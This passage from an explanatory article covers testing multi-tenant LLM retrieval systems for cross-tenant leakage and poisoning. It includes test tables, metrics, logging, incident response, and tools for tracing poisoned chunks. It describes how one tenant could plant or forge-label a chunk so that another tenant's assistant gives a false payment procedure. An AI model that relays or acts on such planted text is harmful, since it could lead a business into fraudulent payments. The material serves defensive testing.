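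The tianpan.co blog post *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* recommends signing in as tenant B rather than just running a search with B's filter. A hand-typed filter would bypass the login code, which may be where the fault is.

A clean result is weak evidence that the filter works unless A's page would have come first without it. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, compared results with and without a filter, using invented refund policies from two tenants. Without the filter, the other tenant's policy had a similarity of 0.805 to the question and ranked above the asking tenant's own policy, at 0.716. With the filter, the tenant's own policy came first. A provider can run the unfiltered test on a private copy of its system.

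| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ask the question as A | A's page ranks first |
| Ask as B on a private copy with the filter off | A's page ranks above B's |
| Ask as B through every read path, including the API, agent tools, summaries, exports and graph lookups | B's page appears and A's never does |
| As B, request A's page and its preview by ID | The same "not found" reply as for an ID that doesn't exist |
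| As B, leave the tenant or namespace out of the request | The server takes it from B's session, or returns an error or nothing |
| Ask as A, then as B, then in the opposite order with a new question | Each account gets its own colour, so they share no cache |
| As B, discuss permits over several turns and sessions | No trace of A's page |
| Upload as A with B's number in the form, file name, path and metadata | The server refuses the page or stores it under A |
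| Upload as A, marked "shared" or "public" | No other tenant can retrieve the page |
| On a private copy, remove the label from A's page in the index | B's search doesn't return it |
| On a private copy, change that label to B's | The ownership recheck discards the page; without a recheck, B retrieves it |
| As A, try to add, overwrite, relabel and delete chunks in B's space | Every attempt fails, and B's stored chunks stay the same |
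| Edit A's page, then re-index the whole store | Both pages keep their labels, and B still sees only its own |
| Delete A's page | It disappears from A's searches too, on every path |
| As A, upload many near-copies of the page | B still gets all the chunks of its own that it got before |

After each attempted write, the tester should check the database rather than rely on the response, because some code changes a record before returning an error. AI in Testing Daily cites Meteroid, a billing system where, as in ChromaDB, a logged-in user could change another customer's records because a lookup by ID didn't check the tenant.

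The near-copies test detects the kind of filter that, in Arceo and Narsing's scaling test, kept out all text from other tenants but also lost most of the tenant's own. Tenant A needs to upload more copies than the search's candidate pool can hold. Tenant B should have at least five chunks on the subject, so the tester can count how many of them still appear in the top five results.

### What to measure

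Arceo and Narsing define the cross-tenant leakage rate as the share of cross-tenant probes that return at least one unauthorised chunk. A matching measure for poisoning uses the victim's queries:

leakage rate = A's probes that return at least one of B's chunks ÷ all of A's probes

poisoning rate = B's queries whose prompt contains A's marker ÷ all of B's queries

A forged label can produce a leakage rate of zero and a poisoning rate of 100 percent in the same system, so a provider needs to measure both and state exactly what it counted. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) defines "cross-tenant leakage rate" as the share of attempts in which the assistant's answer discloses another tenant's information. If the search returns another tenant's chunk but the model doesn't mention it, the test counts as a failure under Arceo and Narsing's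 definition but a success under this one.

The tester should record separately whether the search retrieved the marker, whether it entered the prompt, and whether it changed the answer. Each combination points to a different fault:

| Retrieved | In the prompt | In the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The separation held, if the two control tests worked |
| Yes | No | No | The search filter failed and a later check caught the page |
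| Yes | Yes | No | The separation failed, but the model didn't use the text |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The poisoning succeeded |
| No | No | Yes | A stored answer, conversation memory or an unlogged path supplied the text |

Only the first row is a pass. In the second row, the poisoning rate is zero, but the system depends on a single remaining check.

Software can search the retrieved chunks and the prompt for the reference code, but checking the answer takes more care. In the marker experiment described earlier, Eric also read all 15 replies, because a reply may quote a marker while refusing to follow the text, or follow the text without quoting the marker. In the parking test, an answer that says "the permits are lilac" is a failure even without the code. An answer such as "One document says lilac, but yours says grey" doesn't mislead B, but it still shows that the separation failed.

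### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a fault lets A's page through at random with probability p on each query. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | True rate could still be as high as |
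|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

A run of 300 clean trials could still miss a fault rate of 1 percent, which would mean ten poisoned prompts in every thousand queries on the subject. Ruling out the rate of two in a thousand from the earlier worked estimate takes about 1,500 clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. In Eric's experiment, the model generated five replies from each search result. These count as five trials of the model but only one of the filter, and Eric warns against treating them as five separate attacks on the search.

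A bigger problem is that many filter faults aren't random. If a programmer forgot the filter in the weekly summary, the fault appears in every summary but never on the main search page, so testing only the main page can't find it. One question sent through the summary will find it, but if summaries make up one in a thousand queries, a random sample of 1,000 queries from ordinary traffic will miss it 37 percent of the time.

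The tester should therefore list the paths from the code, including scheduled jobs and old API versions, and test each one before repeating any. Repeating tests helps find faults that depend on timing, such as a pooled connection that keeps the last user's tenant number. For these faults, A and B should send many requests at the same time. Most of these tests can run automatically before every release, which is when tianpan.co recommends running its version.

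### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

If the provider hasn't recorded what each prompt contained, it can't find out later who received a planted chunk. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) assumes a log of the question, the answer, the document IDs, the chunk boundaries and the exact text that went into the prompt. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds each chunk's rank, its source and a hash of its text. A shared service should also record the session's tenant, the path the query took, and whether the answer came from a cache.

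Providers can also use these logs to detect poisoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest looking for a document that dominates the results in many unrelated sessions. Providers with separate tenants can use a much stricter rule that no chunk should appear in two tenants' results unless it comes from an approved shared page. Searching the logs daily for exceptions takes few resources. This search would miss a chunk with a forged label that only B retrieves, so it should also compare each chunk's registered uploader with the tenant that received it.

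The logs contain customers' questions and documents, so they need the same tenant separation as the store. Letting every support engineer read them would also leak customer data.

### Stopping the route and finding the text

In the wholesaler example, suppose B's clerk reports that the assistant gave the wrong procedure for changed bank details. The provider finds a1, A's planted chunk, in the prompt. It should first close the route the chunk took, for example by switching off the faulty feature or making it return nothing, and block further uploads from A. Before deleting anything, it should copy the chunk, its label, its upload record and the relevant logs, because these show how the chunk got in. It should also warn B at once, since a payment may already be on its way.

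Next, the provider uses the upload register to find everything else that A uploaded, because a search by label would miss any chunks with forged labels. A search by hash finds identical copies under other accounts. Changing one word changes the hash, so an administrator should also search the whole store for chunks similar to a1.

The provider then searches the logs for every query that retrieved any of these chunks and lists the tenants, users, dates and answers. If the provider keeps logs for only 30 days and a1 was in the store for six months, the list is incomplete, and the provider should assume that every tenant exposed to the route may have received the text.

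### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Sometimes the provider has only a wrong answer and doesn't know which chunk caused it. RAGForensics, described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from the user's question and the reported answer:

1. It retrieves the top k texts for the question.
2. A language model judges whether each text pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
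3. It sets the flagged texts aside and searches again, so that lower-ranked texts move up.
4. It stops when it has found k texts that the model considers harmless.

The researchers tested the tracing method on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question collections, with five planted texts per question. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of texts correctly. At worst, it missed 3.2 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. If the system gives the same wrong answer after the flagged texts are removed, poisoning probably didn't cause the error. The method can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one.

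Largely the same team later built RAGOrigin, presented in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). They report that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between the planted text and the answer. In the earlier paper, RAGForensics stayed above 96 percent accuracy against two disguises, so its robustness seems to depend on which disguise the attacker uses.

RAGOrigin gives the model successive blocks of k texts, in order of rank, and checks whether each block reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when half of the blocks tested don't. For example, if k is five and the first two blocks reproduce the error but the next two don't, it examines those 20 texts. It scores each text on how similar it is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how strongly it leads a model to the wrong answer. It then sorts the texts into two groups by their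 average score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

Unlike the two earlier methods, TRACE doesn't need someone to notice the wrong answer first, so a provider could run it before any customer complains. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that TRACE detected poisoned texts better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

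These tools are designed for stores with one owner. In a shared store, the provider should first apply the ownership recheck to the chunks in the logged prompt, because the recheck does not depend on a model's judgement. Tracing is more useful when the register is wrong or when the text came from inside B. Even then, a person should check the flagged texts before deleting them. RAGForensics does not test whether a text is true, so it would also flag B's own outdated handbook if that caused the error.

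Repeating B's search may also fail to return a1 if the fault was intermittent or the provider has already fixed it. Cui and Liu avoid this problem by replaying the logged prompt with a suspicious passage masked and checking whether the wrong answer disappears. Their method can identify a single sentence inside a chunk, which would help if A had inserted a sentence into one of B's own pages. That precision isn't needed to remove A's document, since none of it belongs in B's answers.

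### Removing every copy

Deleting an original document may leave its text in the copy that the system searches. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, tested this with a refund policy in which an unreviewed edit had changed the refund period from 30 days to 180. When Eric withdrew the edit without rebuilding the searchable copy, all five test queries still put the 180-day version in the prompt. After the rebuild, none did. This result was certain in advance, because the test system read only the searchable copy, which changed only during a rebuild. The test shows how a withdrawn document can survive but doesn't measure how often this happens.

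Deletion from the index itself seems to work well. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, confirmed that a record ranked first for a query, deleted it by its ID, waited two to five seconds on the systems that delete with a delay, and searched again. In 270 trials on five vector search systems, the deleted record never appeared in the top 40. By the formula above, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.1 percent, or higher because the trials reused the same 18 records. Providers can use the same procedure for their own deletion tests.

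The same paper argues that deleted records leave an "echo" in later results, but the evidence is weak. The paper compares the top five results before and after deleting the first of them, and finds a larger change than when it deletes a record outside the top five. Any correct deletion would produce that difference, because removing the first result moves another record into the top five. This would also explain why rebuilding the index didn't remove the effect.

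*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) found that three index implementations left deleted embeddings on disk, where someone with the raw files could recover them. This threatens secrecy but doesn't affect B's answers, because searches skip deleted records. Backups pose a greater poisoning risk, because restoring one can make a1 searchable again. The provider should keep a list of hashes of removed records and check the index against it after every restore.

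The hardest copies to find are texts that the assistant wrote. If a weekly summary for B drew on a1, it contains the planted procedure in new words, under B's label and with its own hash. Conversation memory can hold the procedure too. Searches by uploader and hash will miss both, so the provider has to use the logs to find every stored text generated from a prompt that contained a planted chunk. It should delete those texts along with any cached results and answers, then rebuild the index from the source documents. The labels should come from the upload register, because copying them from the old index would preserve any forged ones.

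### Telling the tenants and testing again

Each affected tenant needs to know which questions led the system to retrieve planted text, who asked them and when, and what the assistant answered. B can then check whether anyone changed a supplier's bank details during that period or copied the false procedure into its handbook. If the fault also let tenants read one another's documents, the provider also has a leak to report, and contracts or data-protection law may set a deadline.

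Before switching the feature back on, the provider should repeat the marker test on the path that failed and then on all the others, because a programmer who forgot the filter once may have copied the same code elsewhere. It should also ask the clerk's original question as B, in a new session and with empty caches, and confirm that the assistant again says to ring the supplier on the number on file.
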